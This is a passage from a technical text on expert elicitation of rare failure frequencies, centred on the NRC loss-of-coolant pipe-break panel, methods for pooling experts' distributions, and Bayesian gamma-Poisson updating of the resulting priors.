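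The panel also agreed to leave out stuck valves, earthquakes, dropped cranes, counterfeit parts and deliberately skipped inspections. It assumed that plants would keep operating much as they had before. Most panellists expected no dramatic change in the industry's attitude to safety, and the organisers made no adjustment for it. The resulting frequencies therefore cover only ordinary ageing in well-regulated plants, and anyone estimating the total risk has to add the other causes.

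### Base cases and ratios

The questions did not require anyone to state an absolute frequency. The panel defined five base cases for piping, each combining a particular pipe system with certain ways of failing, such as corrosion cracking in a 30-inch pipe. Four panellists then calculated frequencies for these cases, two using operating records and two using models of crack growth.

One of the four, William Galyean, began with 2,647 American reactor-years in which no pipe had broken badly enough to count as even the smallest LOCA. Starting from a default prior, he got a frequency of 0.5/2,600, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the same as the Jeffreys prior would give. He divided this among the pipe systems according to their shares of recorded cracks and leaks. He assumed that the frequency falls by half an order of magnitude, roughly a factor of three, from each break size to the next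 larger one. Earlier estimates and some research on leaks supported that factor, but no large break had ever occurred to check it against.

For the smallest breaks, the two calculations from operating records always agreed to within a factor of ten, but the crack models differed by seven orders of magnitude for one nozzle. This was mainly because one modeller assumed that a protective sleeve inside the nozzle had failed and the other assumed that it was intact. The whole panel reviewed the calculations and the reasons for such gaps. Most panellists who used the base cases chose those from operating records.

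Each panellist then picked the systems most likely to break and compared them with a base case. In the NRC's example, a panellist thinks that a system for removing leftover heat is 100 times as likely as corrosion cracking in the main pipe to cause a break of the smallest category. The ratio falls to 50, 20, 10 and 5 for the next four categories, and to zero for the largest, because none of that system's pipes is big enough. Panellists gave a middle value for every ratio, with lower and upper bounds for a 90% range.

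The argument for ratios is that an engineer who has spent decades examining cracked pipes can compare two systems more easily than judge a frequency of one in a million. A training exercise offered some support. Panellists and organisers gave 90% ranges for facts about the health of American men. The true answer fell within 61% of their ranges for disease rates and about 72% of their later ranges for ratios between age groups. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, a peer review of the pipe-break study, also approved of ratios as a way around people's difficulty with small probabilities. But someone must still estimate the frequency of the base case. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, even a perfect ratio gives an answer that is wrong by the same factor, and everyone who used that base case shares the error.

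### A day with each panellist

The panellists worked on the questionnaire at their own institutions for one to four months. Each then spent a full day with a team of technical specialists, an expert on elicitation and two note-takers. These individual meetings kept the more forceful panellists from influencing the others.

The team's main job was to compare each panellist's numbers with the reasons given for them. Often they did not match, for example when someone described a type of cracking as a serious concern but gave it a small ratio. The team and the panellist would then work out which needed to change. No two panellists reached their answers in exactly the same way, and a few gave absolute frequencies, which the team converted into ratios.

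After the sessions, the panellists had another one to four months to revise their answers. They then met to see the preliminary results and hear the arguments behind them, including the reasons for unusual estimates. Everyone could then change their answers, but most did not. The procedure therefore resembled IDEA's, although the panel spent far more time on it than the Australian aircraft panel did.

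### From three numbers to a frequency

The analysts treated each panellist's three numbers as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. When the 95th percentile was proportionally further from the median than the 5th was, they joined two half-curves of different widths at the median.

They then multiplied the base case by the ratio. Suppose a base case has a median of one in a million a year and a 95th percentile three times as high, and a panellist gives a ratio of 20 with an upper bound of 100. The median of the product is 20 in a million. If the two uncertainties are independent, the 95th percentile is higher than the median by a factor of

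exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 5)²)) = 7.0

or about 140 in a million. Adding up the results for all the systems gave the panellist's total. For the percentiles, the analysts assumed that if one system was worse than expected, the others would be too. This widens the distribution of the total but does not affect its mean.

The means were more of a problem because some panellists gave an upper bound 1,000 times their middle value. A lognormal curve through those two points has a mean 6,747 times its median, which is almost seven times the panellist's upper bound. The analysts therefore cut off each curve at its 99.9th percentile and assigned the remaining 0.1% of the probability to that point. In this extreme case, the cut reduces the mean to about 1,300 times the median. Nobody had elicited the 99.9th percentile, so this fivefold reduction depended on the analysts' choice of cut-off. They considered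 it reasonably conservative, but any other point beyond the 95th percentile would have fitted the panellists' answers equally well.

The analysts also adjusted for overconfidence. In the training exercise, 206 of 299 ranges (69%) had contained the true answer, when 90% should have. The analysts widened only the ranges of panellists who had given relatively narrow ones, because widening everyone's would have raised some of the means and 95th percentiles by more than they thought they could justify. Without the adjustment, the results would have been modestly lower.

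Brothers doubted that any adjustment was appropriate, since people who are overconfident about disease statistics may be well calibrated in their own field. But most experts on Cooke's panels were overconfident on seed questions from their own subjects, which is evidence against his view. A different problem with the adjustment is that an expert may give a narrow range because they know more than the others. Seed questions drawn from the panel's large database of cracks and leaks could have helped to distinguish such knowledge from overconfidence.

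### The estimates

For each category, the analysts combined the panellists' figures with a geometric mean, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. These are the yearly frequencies for a plant at the fleet's average age of 25 years, after the adjustment for overconfidence:

| Flow of more than (gallons a minute) | Break diameter, pressurised-water (inches) | 5th percentile, pressurised-water | Median, pressurised-water | Mean, pressurised-water | 95th percentile, pressurised-water | Mean, boiling-water |
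|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,500 | 1.6 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 3 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 25,000 | 7 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 14 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
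| 500,000 | 31 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The mean frequency of the smallest break in a pressurised-water reactor is about one in 140 reactor-years, and that of the largest is about one in 34 million. Uncertainty grows with break size. The 95th percentile is 33 times the 5th for the smallest break and about 2,300 times the 5th for the largest. For the largest break, the mean is also 24 times the median. In a boiling-water reactor, no pipe is large enough for the top category, so the figure for that category refers to a rupture of the reactor vessel.

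The panellists agreed about which systems and types of cracking mattered but much less about the numbers. To show this, the analysts calculated 95% confidence bounds around each group estimate, and the widest spanned three orders of magnitude. They treated the panellists as a sample of opinion whose errors were as likely to be too high as too low, so the bounds don't account for an error that the whole panel shares. Such an error could easily come from a common base case.

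For a break of about seven inches in a pressurised-water reactor, the panel's mean frequency was almost 200 times lower than WASH-1400's figure for a large break. It was much closer to the estimate in a 1999 study, which multiplied the frequency of recorded leaks by an assumed chance that a leak becomes a break. The panel's figures for large breaks were lower than that study's by less than a factor of three, but its figures for medium breaks were about four times as high for boiling-water reactors and 20 times as high for pressurised-water reactors. The NRC called the generally good agreement "somewhat surprising" because the methods were so different. However, the two studies were not fully independent, because both relied on much of the same operating experience and Galyean was an author of the earlier one.

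### The check against small breaks

Small breaks were the only ones that had happened often enough to provide a check. The analysts compared the elicited means with the record up to the end of 2006:

| Small breaks (per year) | Elicited mean | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pressurised-water reactors | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| – steam generator tubes only | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
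| – all other small breaks | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

(The elicited parts do not add up to the total because geometric means do not add.)

The match looks good partly because the organisers had told the panellists, before they answered, that tubes had ruptured four times in 1,133 reactor-years, a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻³ a year. The panel's estimate of 3.7 × 10⁻³ shows mainly that it accepted this rate. For the other small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, where the panel used more of its own judgement, the estimate was almost five times the observed rate. The analysts attributed the difference to a recently discovered form of corrosion cracking, which the panellists expected to cause more failures than it had so far. That expectation may have been sensible, but the past record could not confirm the resulting estimate.

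The check is even less informative about the largest breaks. The panel's mean frequency for them is 250,000 times lower than for the smallest, which is too low to test against the operating record. The 1999 study counted 3,362 reactor-years for Western-designed pressurised-water reactors. If the true frequency of the largest break were one per 100,000 reactor-years, more than 300 times the panel's mean, a record of that length would have a 97% chance of containing no such break.

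Small and large breaks also happen differently. Most of the recorded small breaks in pressurised-water reactors were ruptures of thin tubes, whereas the largest breaks would require a thick main pipe to fail all at once. Someone who knew exactly how often tubes rupture could still misjudge how quickly the frequency falls as breaks get bigger, and the estimates for the largest breaks depend mostly on that judgement.

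### Three ways to combine the panel

The analysts tested how much the results depended on the shape of the curves, the links between systems, the adjustment for overconfidence and the method of combining the panellists' estimates. The method of combining estimates mattered most. Besides the geometric mean, the analysts tried the arithmetic mean of the panellists' figures and an equally weighted average of their whole distributions, called a mixture. Tregoning and colleagues report that both alternatives gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles than the geometric mean.

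Suppose nine experts give mean frequencies spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ a year. Their geometric mean is 10⁻⁸. Their arithmetic mean, which is also the mean of the mixture of their distributions, is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, or 16 times as high. The most pessimistic expert accounts for more than two-thirds of the arithmetic mean. The gap between the two means grows as experts disagree more, and individual estimates in the pipe-break study differed by several orders of magnitude.

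The analysts preferred the geometric mean because it stayed close to the panel's median, so no single member could dominate the result. Brothers defended the choice with an example in which five experts give values near one in a million and a sixth gives one in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is 17.5 in a million, while the geometric mean is 2.2 in a million. If the sixth expert is mistaken, using the lower figure avoids needless expense.

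But the sixth expert might be the only one who has noticed a real danger, in which case the expense would be justified. The geometric mean is also sensitive to low outliers. If the sixth expert in Brothers's example gives one in 100 million instead, the geometric mean drops to about half the majority's value, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. Brothers knew this, but argued that the geometric mean suited the study because most of its outliers were high. That argument relies on seeing the answers before choosing the formula, which structured elicitation is supposed to prevent.

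The NRC also justified a central group estimate by pointing out that groups guess almanac facts better than most of their members do. It argued that the comparison was fair because the panellists, though experts on pipes, had no direct expertise in the frequency of breaks nobody had seen. This does not quite support the conclusion. Averaging improves a group's guesses when some people guess too high and others too low, but twelve engineers who have studied the same base cases and records may all be wrong in the same direction.

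The NRC published the alternative sets of numbers without recommending one for general use, and told users to consider the purpose of their analysis. When its staff chose a new break size for a proposed rule on emergency cooling, they looked at all the results of the sensitivity tests, not just the geometric means. Publishing the alternatives was more honest than hiding the disagreement behind one figure, but it also lets someone who wants a low frequency and someone who wants a high one cite the same study.

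### What made pipe breaks a manageable subject

The panel had several advantages that panels studying other technologies may lack. Engineers understand fairly well how pipes fail. The panellists could list the main causes, such as corrosion, repeated heating and cooling, and vibration, and match each to the metals and pipe systems it affects. They also added a category for mechanisms that nobody had anticipated. Models of crack growth were poor at predicting absolute frequencies, but they could show which changes made a break more or less likely. Reinforcing a weld, for example, greatly reduced the calculated chance of failure.

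There were also many precursors. By June 2004, an international database contained about 4,600 pipe failures, nearly 3,200 of them in the United States, and almost all were far less serious than a loss-of-coolant accident. Many panellists thought the number of cracks and leaks from a given mechanism was generally a good guide to how likely it was to cause a break. They knew of exceptions. Hydrogen explosions burst pipes at the Hamaoka plant in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany without a prior leak, and in 1986 an 18-inch pipe at the Surry plant in Virginia ruptured after flowing water had worn its wall thin.

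Old records remain relevant because the same reactors run for decades under similar rules, and analysts can count their exposure in reactor-years. But those records were not always a reliable guide. Around 1980, a form of corrosion cracking spread through boiling-water reactors, and for about four years inspectors found cracks roughly ten times as often as before, until the industry learned to control it. The panel expected break frequencies to change little in the 15 years after the elicitation. Over 35 years, its estimates for the larger breaks rose by up to a factor of ten, largely because a new damage mechanism might appear.

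Anyone considering this method for another technology can therefore ask whether specialists can name the main ways it fails, whether operators record the lesser failures that come first, and whether next year's design will resemble last year's. If makers replace the design every few months, a base case calculated from old records might describe a system that no longer exists. Even with its advantages, the pipe-break panel disagreed by orders of magnitude about the largest breaks, so a panel without them should expect to disagree at least as much.

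## Combining the experts' answers into one prior

Three experts estimate the yearly rate of a catastrophic failure that has never happened. The first says 10⁻² (once in 100 years), the second 10⁻⁴ and the third 10⁻⁶. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 3.4 × 10⁻³, or about one failure in 300 years. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 years. The choice of formula alone changes the estimate by a factor of 34.

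As in the pipe-break study, the highest answer dominates the arithmetic mean, while low answers can pull down the geometric mean. If the third expert said 10⁻¹², the arithmetic mean would hardly move, but the geometric mean would fall to 10⁻⁶. If that expert said the failure was impossible, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other two answered.

Both means also leave out how unsure each expert is. A prior has to be a whole distribution, so the analyst needs a rule for combining distributions.

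### Three ways to pool distributions

We can keep the arithmetic simple by giving each expert an exponential distribution whose mean is the rate they stated. The probability that the true rate exceeds x is then e^(−x/mean), and the 90% range runs from about a twentieth of the mean to three times the mean.

The linear pool, or mixture, is a weighted average of the experts' densities:

p(λ) = w₁f₁(λ) + w₂f₂(λ) + w₃f₃(λ)

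The weights add up to 1. They can be equal or come from scores on seed questions.

The logarithmic pool raises each density to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

p(λ) = c × f₁(λ)^w₁ × f₂(λ)^w₂ × f₃(λ)^w₃

The constant c makes the total probability 1.

Percentile averaging takes the mean of the experts' 5th percentiles, then of their medians, and so on. The analyst can average the percentiles themselves or their logarithms. With equal weights, the rules give these priors for the yearly rate:

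| Rule | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 3.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Average of percentiles | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 3.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Average of log percentiles | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The linear pool keeps every rate that any expert considers possible, and its mean is the average of the experts' means. Dietrich and List (2014) report in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools both preserve a unanimous opinion and make the pooled probability of an event depend solely on the probabilities the experts gave that event. Listing other accidents beside a gas release therefore does not by itself change the pooled probability of the release.

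A linear pool does not always preserve independence. Suppose two experts both say that two safeguards fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a failure probability of 10⁻² and the other 10⁻⁴. If the experts are weighted equally, the pooled probability that both safeguards fail is about twice the product of their separate pooled probabilities. This is reasonable, because seeing one safeguard fail would suggest that the pessimistic expert was right, and so that the other safeguard is more likely to fail too.

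Percentile averaging gives a misleadingly narrow prior here. It gives only a 5% chance that the rate is below 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the linear pool gives 61%, because two of the three experts think such a low rate is likely. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two methods always have the same mean and that percentile averaging always has the smaller variance. They saw this as a possible advantage, and Taylor and Meng likewise list the linear pool's tendency to produce wide distributions as a limitation.

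Data from expert panels are strong evidence against percentile averaging. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested this method on the seed questions from 49 studies. The averaged percentiles failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 studies, compared with two for equally weighted linear pools and three for performance-weighted ones. Cooke attributes the failures to thin tails, which arise because the averaged density at each percentile is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities and so is always close to the smallest of them.

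The logarithmic pool's mean of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ is less than a thousandth of the linear pool's. The third expert's exponential distribution, with a mean of 10⁻⁶, gives rates above 10⁻⁴ a probability of only e^(−100), so that expert in effect vetoes those rates. This result depends on the shape of the experts' distributions. If they were equally wide lognormals with the same three means, the logarithmic pool's mean would be 10⁻⁴, the geometric mean of the three.

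The pooled prior is also sensitive to the experts' weights. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) compares three automatic ways of weighting four experts who had estimated a component's chance of survival. One gave a single expert all the weight, another split it 96 to 4 between two experts, and the third weighted all four almost equally. The pooled priors were still similar, because the experts' means ranged only from 0.70 to 0.95. With the three experts here, the first method would give all the weight to the highest estimate, and the pooled mean would be 10⁻², over 3,000 times the mean under equal weights.

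### Which rule fits which disagreement

The linear pool makes most sense when one expert has the right model of the technology and nobody knows which one. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that expected losses are proportional to probabilities, so the possibility that the risk is 1% should matter more than the difference between two tiny estimates.

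One reader gave a counterexample to averaging the experts' probabilities. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, the average is about one in 100, which makes the ticket seem well worth buying. Another reader described a case in which the tenth person is right. Nine people guess that a certain genetic sequence is unlikely to be in any virus they will catch, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone, and so needs to know why the outlier disagrees.

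The logarithmic approach has the better forecasting record on ordinary yes-or-no questions, where it amounts to averaging the experts' log odds. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 pool to about 0.03, whereas their arithmetic mean is 0.25. The paper also cites studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real data, and people who replied to the essay reported similar results from the forecasting site Metaculus. Like results on seed questions, however, these provide little evidence about rates of one in a million.

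Averaging the experts' probabilities gives the wrong answer when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two inspectors both start with a 1% probability that a vessel is cracked, and each then finds different evidence that raises it to 10%. Any average of their answers is 10%. But each inspector's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so together it multiplies them by 121, which gives a probability of 55%. Dietrich and List recommend a multiplicative rule when experts have separate evidence and reserve the logarithmic pool for experts who share the same information. A panel that has worked through a common dossier is closer to the shared-information case.

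### How a mixture learns

For a catastrophic failure, the linear pool has another advantage: new data can show which expert was closer to the truth. The analyst multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If each expert is certain of the rate they stated, the Poisson formula supplies those probabilities and leads to these weights:

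| Expert's yearly rate | Starting weight | Weight after 100 years with no event | Weight after one event in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 33.3% | 15.6% | 97.4% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 33.3% | 42.0% | 2.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 33.3% | 42.4% | 0.03% |
| **Mean of the mixture** | **3.4 × 10⁻³** | **1.6 × 10⁻³** | **9.7 × 10⁻³** |

A century without a failure only halves the mean and barely separates the two lower estimates, while a single failure shifts nearly all the weight to the first expert's estimate. An analyst who had replaced the panel's estimates with the single figure of 10⁻⁴ would keep that figure in either case.

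If we treat each expert's estimate as certain, the mixture's mean cannot exceed 10⁻², even after ten failures in 100 years, because no expert gave a higher rate. Using a full distribution for each expert avoids this.

### Updating before or after pooling

With a logarithmic pool, the analyst gets the same result by updating each expert's distribution and then pooling as by pooling first and then updating. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, because the panel then looks to an outsider like a single person following Bayes' theorem. It holds because the weights add up to 1. If L(λ) is the probability of the data at rate λ, updating first gives

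(f₁L)^w₁ × (f₂L)^w₂ × (f₃L)^w₃ = f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × f₃^w₃ × L

The right-hand side is the pooled prior multiplied by L, which is what pooling first would give.

The three exponential distributions have densities proportional to e^(−bλ), with b equal to 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 years. The logarithmic pool averages these values of b to get 336,700 years. A hundred years without a failure adds 100 to each expert's b, so pooling the updated distributions gives 336,800. Pooling first and then updating gives the same result.

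A linear pool with fixed weights does not have this property:

| Mean yearly rate | Before any data | No event in 100 years | One event in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool: pool, then update | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 9.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Linear pool: update, then pool with equal weights | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Logarithmic pool, either order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

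Dietrich and List argue that when the order matters, someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose evidence. This is a weakness, but an analyst can remove it from the linear pool by updating the weights along with the distributions. The second row is wrong because the experts keep equal weights even after one of them has predicted the event far better than the others.

The logarithmic pool's consistency has a serious drawback. The pool gives a failure within 100 years a probability of only about 0.03%, yet observing one only doubles its mean failure rate. Because the pool's weights never change, the third expert's veto remains in effect despite the evidence against it.

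Dietrich and List point out that external Bayesianity is unique to the logarithmic pool only under further technical assumptions, and that some rules whose weights vary with the experts' opinions also have it. *LLM-Prior* (2025), however, states that no other pooling rule has it. *LLM-Prior* also cites a proof that only the logarithmic pool guarantees a log-concave result, which has a single peak, whenever all the experts' distributions are log-concave. This can be a disadvantage for a divided panel, since a single peak hides the division.

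### Choosing a shape

Before pooling the experts' answers, the analyst usually has to fit a probability distribution to each expert's percentiles. For failure rates, analysts most often use a gamma or lognormal distribution.

A gamma distribution for the failure rate λ has a density proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−*b*λ) and a mean of *a*/*b*. It is roughly equivalent to a record of *a* failures in *b* years of exposure, so it can be updated by adding new failures to *a* and new exposure to *b*. The exponential is the gamma with *a* = 1. A lognormal treats orders of magnitude symmetrically, which is how many experts think about rare events, but it has to be updated numerically.

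To fit a lognormal, the analyst takes the expert's median and calculates the standard deviation of the natural logarithm:

σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645

The mean is then the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). For the earlier expert with percentiles of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, σ is 2.8, which is why the mean was 50 times the median.

A gamma cannot match all three percentiles, but it can match the outer two:

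| Shape | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Probability of a rate above 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| Gamma (a = 0.354, b = 15,300 years) | 10⁻⁸ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | One in 70 million |

The lognormal and the gamma have the same 90% range, but the lognormal's mean is twice the gamma's, and its probability that the rate exceeds one in 1,000 is about 500,000 times higher. The expert never gave that probability, so the analyst should ask for it before choosing a shape. Fitting the gamma to the median and the 95th percentile instead would lower its 5th percentile to about 6 × 10⁻¹³, a value the expert did not give either.

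The classical model spreads probability over a background range in a way that matches all three percentiles, but the mean depends on where that range ends. If the background is flat on a logarithmic scale, raising the highest rate considered from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² quadruples this expert's mean.

Sometimes an expert thinks that the failure may be physically impossible. A gamma or lognormal distribution can't represent this belief, because each puts all its probability on rates above zero. The analyst can instead use a mixture that gives some probability to a rate of exactly zero and the rest to one of these distributions. Suppose an expert gives even odds that the failure is impossible and, if it is possible, describes its rate with an exponential distribution whose mean is 10⁻² per year. After 100 years with no failure, the probability that it is impossible rises from 50% to 67%. If the mean were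 10⁻⁴ per year, the probability would rise only to 50.2%. A single failure would reduce it to zero in either case.

Experts should separately state the probability that the failure is impossible, because "practically zero" may mean one in a billion. In a logarithmic pool, if one expert gives a failure rate zero probability, the combined probability of that rate is also zero, whatever the other experts say. If every possible rate gets a zero from at least one expert, the pool produces no valid distribution.

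### Priors that pile up near zero

A gamma prior with a tiny mean and a very small a implies that the failure is almost certainly impossible for practical purposes, even if the analyst meant to express only a vague belief in a low rate. For a mean of one in a million, the median is 7 × 10⁻⁷ if a is 1, 6 × 10⁻⁹ if a is 0.1, and 4 × 10⁻³⁵ if a is 0.01. In the last case, a small chance of a much higher rate keeps the mean at one in a million.

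In *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, Xue, Zito and Miller (2024) measured the damage this can do. The Dirichlet is a distribution for a set of probabilities that add up to 1. With two outcomes it becomes the beta distribution, a common prior for the probability of failure per trial. They took a beta prior with a mean of 10⁻³ and a concentration of 10, so it carries about as much weight as ten trials, and calculated how often the 95% interval from 100 trials would contain the true probability. When the true probability equaled the prior mean, the interval contained it only about 10% of the time.

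If the true failure probability is 10⁻³, 100 trials produce no failure about 90% of the time. The prior already has half of its probability below 10⁻³¹. After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% interval ends at about 3 × 10⁻⁵, far below the true value, and the mean falls elevenfold, from 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, even though a clean record was the most likely result. For a catastrophic failure, this error would make a short clean record look like strong evidence of safety.

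Xue and colleagues propose choosing the beta distribution whose density is highest at the target value. In their test, the resulting intervals had a high rate of containing the true value, over a wide range of possible values. But this prior has a mean of about 0.023, more than 20 times the target, which matters if a regulator wants the probability of failure on the next trial. It is safer to elicit percentiles and check the fitted curve with the expert, as SHELF facilitators do.

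### Keeping the experts apart

Cooke mentions Morgan's argument that analysts should not combine experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. *Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey, covers a related approach in which the group's opinion is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the three experts, the analyst would report that the mean rate lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², depending on which expert one believes.

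A range can also be updated. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, use a set of gamma priors whose means run from a lower value to an upper one. After M failures in exposure T, a prior mean v becomes

(M + uv) / (T + u)

where u is the amount of failure-free exposure that would halve the prior mean. In their example of two power lines, the prior range was 0.175 to 0.525 failures a year. With u set at three years, 14 failures in 24 line-years changed it to 0.54 to 0.58.

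Rare failures are harder. If u is 100 years for all three experts, a century with no event changes the range of their means to 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻³, still a factor of 10,000. One event in that century would instead narrow the range to 5 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻², but this apparent agreement depends on the choice of u. With u at 100 years, the lowest prior has a = 0.0001, so it is concentrated near zero and a single failure largely overrides it. If the third expert's prior is the exponential used earlier, u is a million years, and that expert's mean after one event is only 2 × 10⁻⁶. The experts therefore need to say how much evidence would change their minds, as well as what rate they expect.

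A risk model often needs a single prior. A linear pool of the experts' full distributions is a reasonable default because it keeps the high failure rates that some experts consider plausible, and new data can shift its weight toward the expert who was right. The analyst should still publish the separate distributions. If the legal limit is 10⁻³ a year, the pooled mean of 3.4 × 10⁻³ would rule out a license, but the separate distributions show that two of the three experts would grant one.

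## Updating the prior after no events or one event

The analyst can update the panel's prior as the technology operates. If events follow a Poisson process and the prior for their rate is a gamma distribution, the analyst adds the number of events to the distribution's shape parameter and the operating time to its rate parameter.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the gamma(a, b) density by the Poisson probability of k failures in exposure T. Leaving out the factors that do not depend on λ, this gives

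λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) × λ^k × e^(−λT) = λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

The result is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/b, and the observed rate, k/T:

(a + k) / (b + T) = b/(b + T) × a/b + T/(b + T) × k/T

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) describes b as the length of observation that would deserve as much trust as the prior mean. A prior with b = 10,000 years therefore carries as much weight as 10,000 years of exposure, so 20 years without a failure lower its mean by only 0.2%.

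A failure has a much larger effect, and its size depends on a. If T is small compared with b, one failure multiplies the mean by about (a + 1)/a, which is 2 when a is 1 and 11 when a is 0.1. How fast a clean record lowers the estimate depends on b.

### A real update of pipe-break frequencies

Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, updated some of the frequencies from the NRC's pipe-break panel, including the frequency of small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, between half an inch and two inches wide and excluding steam generator tubes. They interpolated between the panel's break sizes, fitted a lognormal distribution and replaced it with a gamma distribution with the same mean and the same ratio of 95th percentile to median. This gave gamma(0.382, 195.2), with exposure in years of actual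 reactor operation.

From 2004 to 2007, these reactors ran for 252.1 reactor-years without a small break. The last row below shows what one break in the same period would have done:

| Small breaks per reactor-year | Distribution | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited prior | gamma(0.382, 195.2) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.96 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻³ |
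| No break in 252.1 years | gamma(0.382, 447.3) | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.54 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| One break in 252.1 years (hypothetical) | gamma(1.382, 447.3) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻³ |

The 252 years without a break more than halved the mean, because the prior carried the weight of fewer than 252 years of observation. Every percentile fell by the same factor, so the estimate is no more precise in relative terms, and the 95th percentile is still about 5,600 times the 5th. One break would have cut that ratio to 26, almost entirely by ruling out the lowest rates, and the 95th percentile would have stayed at its prior value.

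With so few events, the result can depend on how one leak is classified. In 1991 a reactor leaked for some 16 hours at an average of about 80 gallons a minute, but the flow briefly reached about 130. The threshold for a small break is 100. The pipe-break study counted this leak as a small break, but the database that Eide and colleagues used did not. Counting it triples the estimate based on the 1988–2007 record alone, from 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³. If the same leak had happened in 2005, its classification would have determined which of the last two rows of the table applied.

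### How much exposure a prior is worth

For breaks wider than six inches, the fitted prior was gamma(0.295, 109,100), with a mean of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Eide and colleagues did not update it. Pressurised-water reactors ran for 1,179 reactor-years between 1988 and 2007. Updating the prior with all of those years and no large break would lower the mean by about 1%. One large break in that period would raise it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times the prior mean.

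The parameter b does not measure how much the experts knew. Nobody on the panel had seen anything close to 109,100 reactor-years of operation. That value comes from the fit, in which b equals a divided by the mean, so a lower mean gives a larger b for the same spread. The small-break prior is equivalent to only 195 reactor-years, although thousands of reactor-years of records were available for it.

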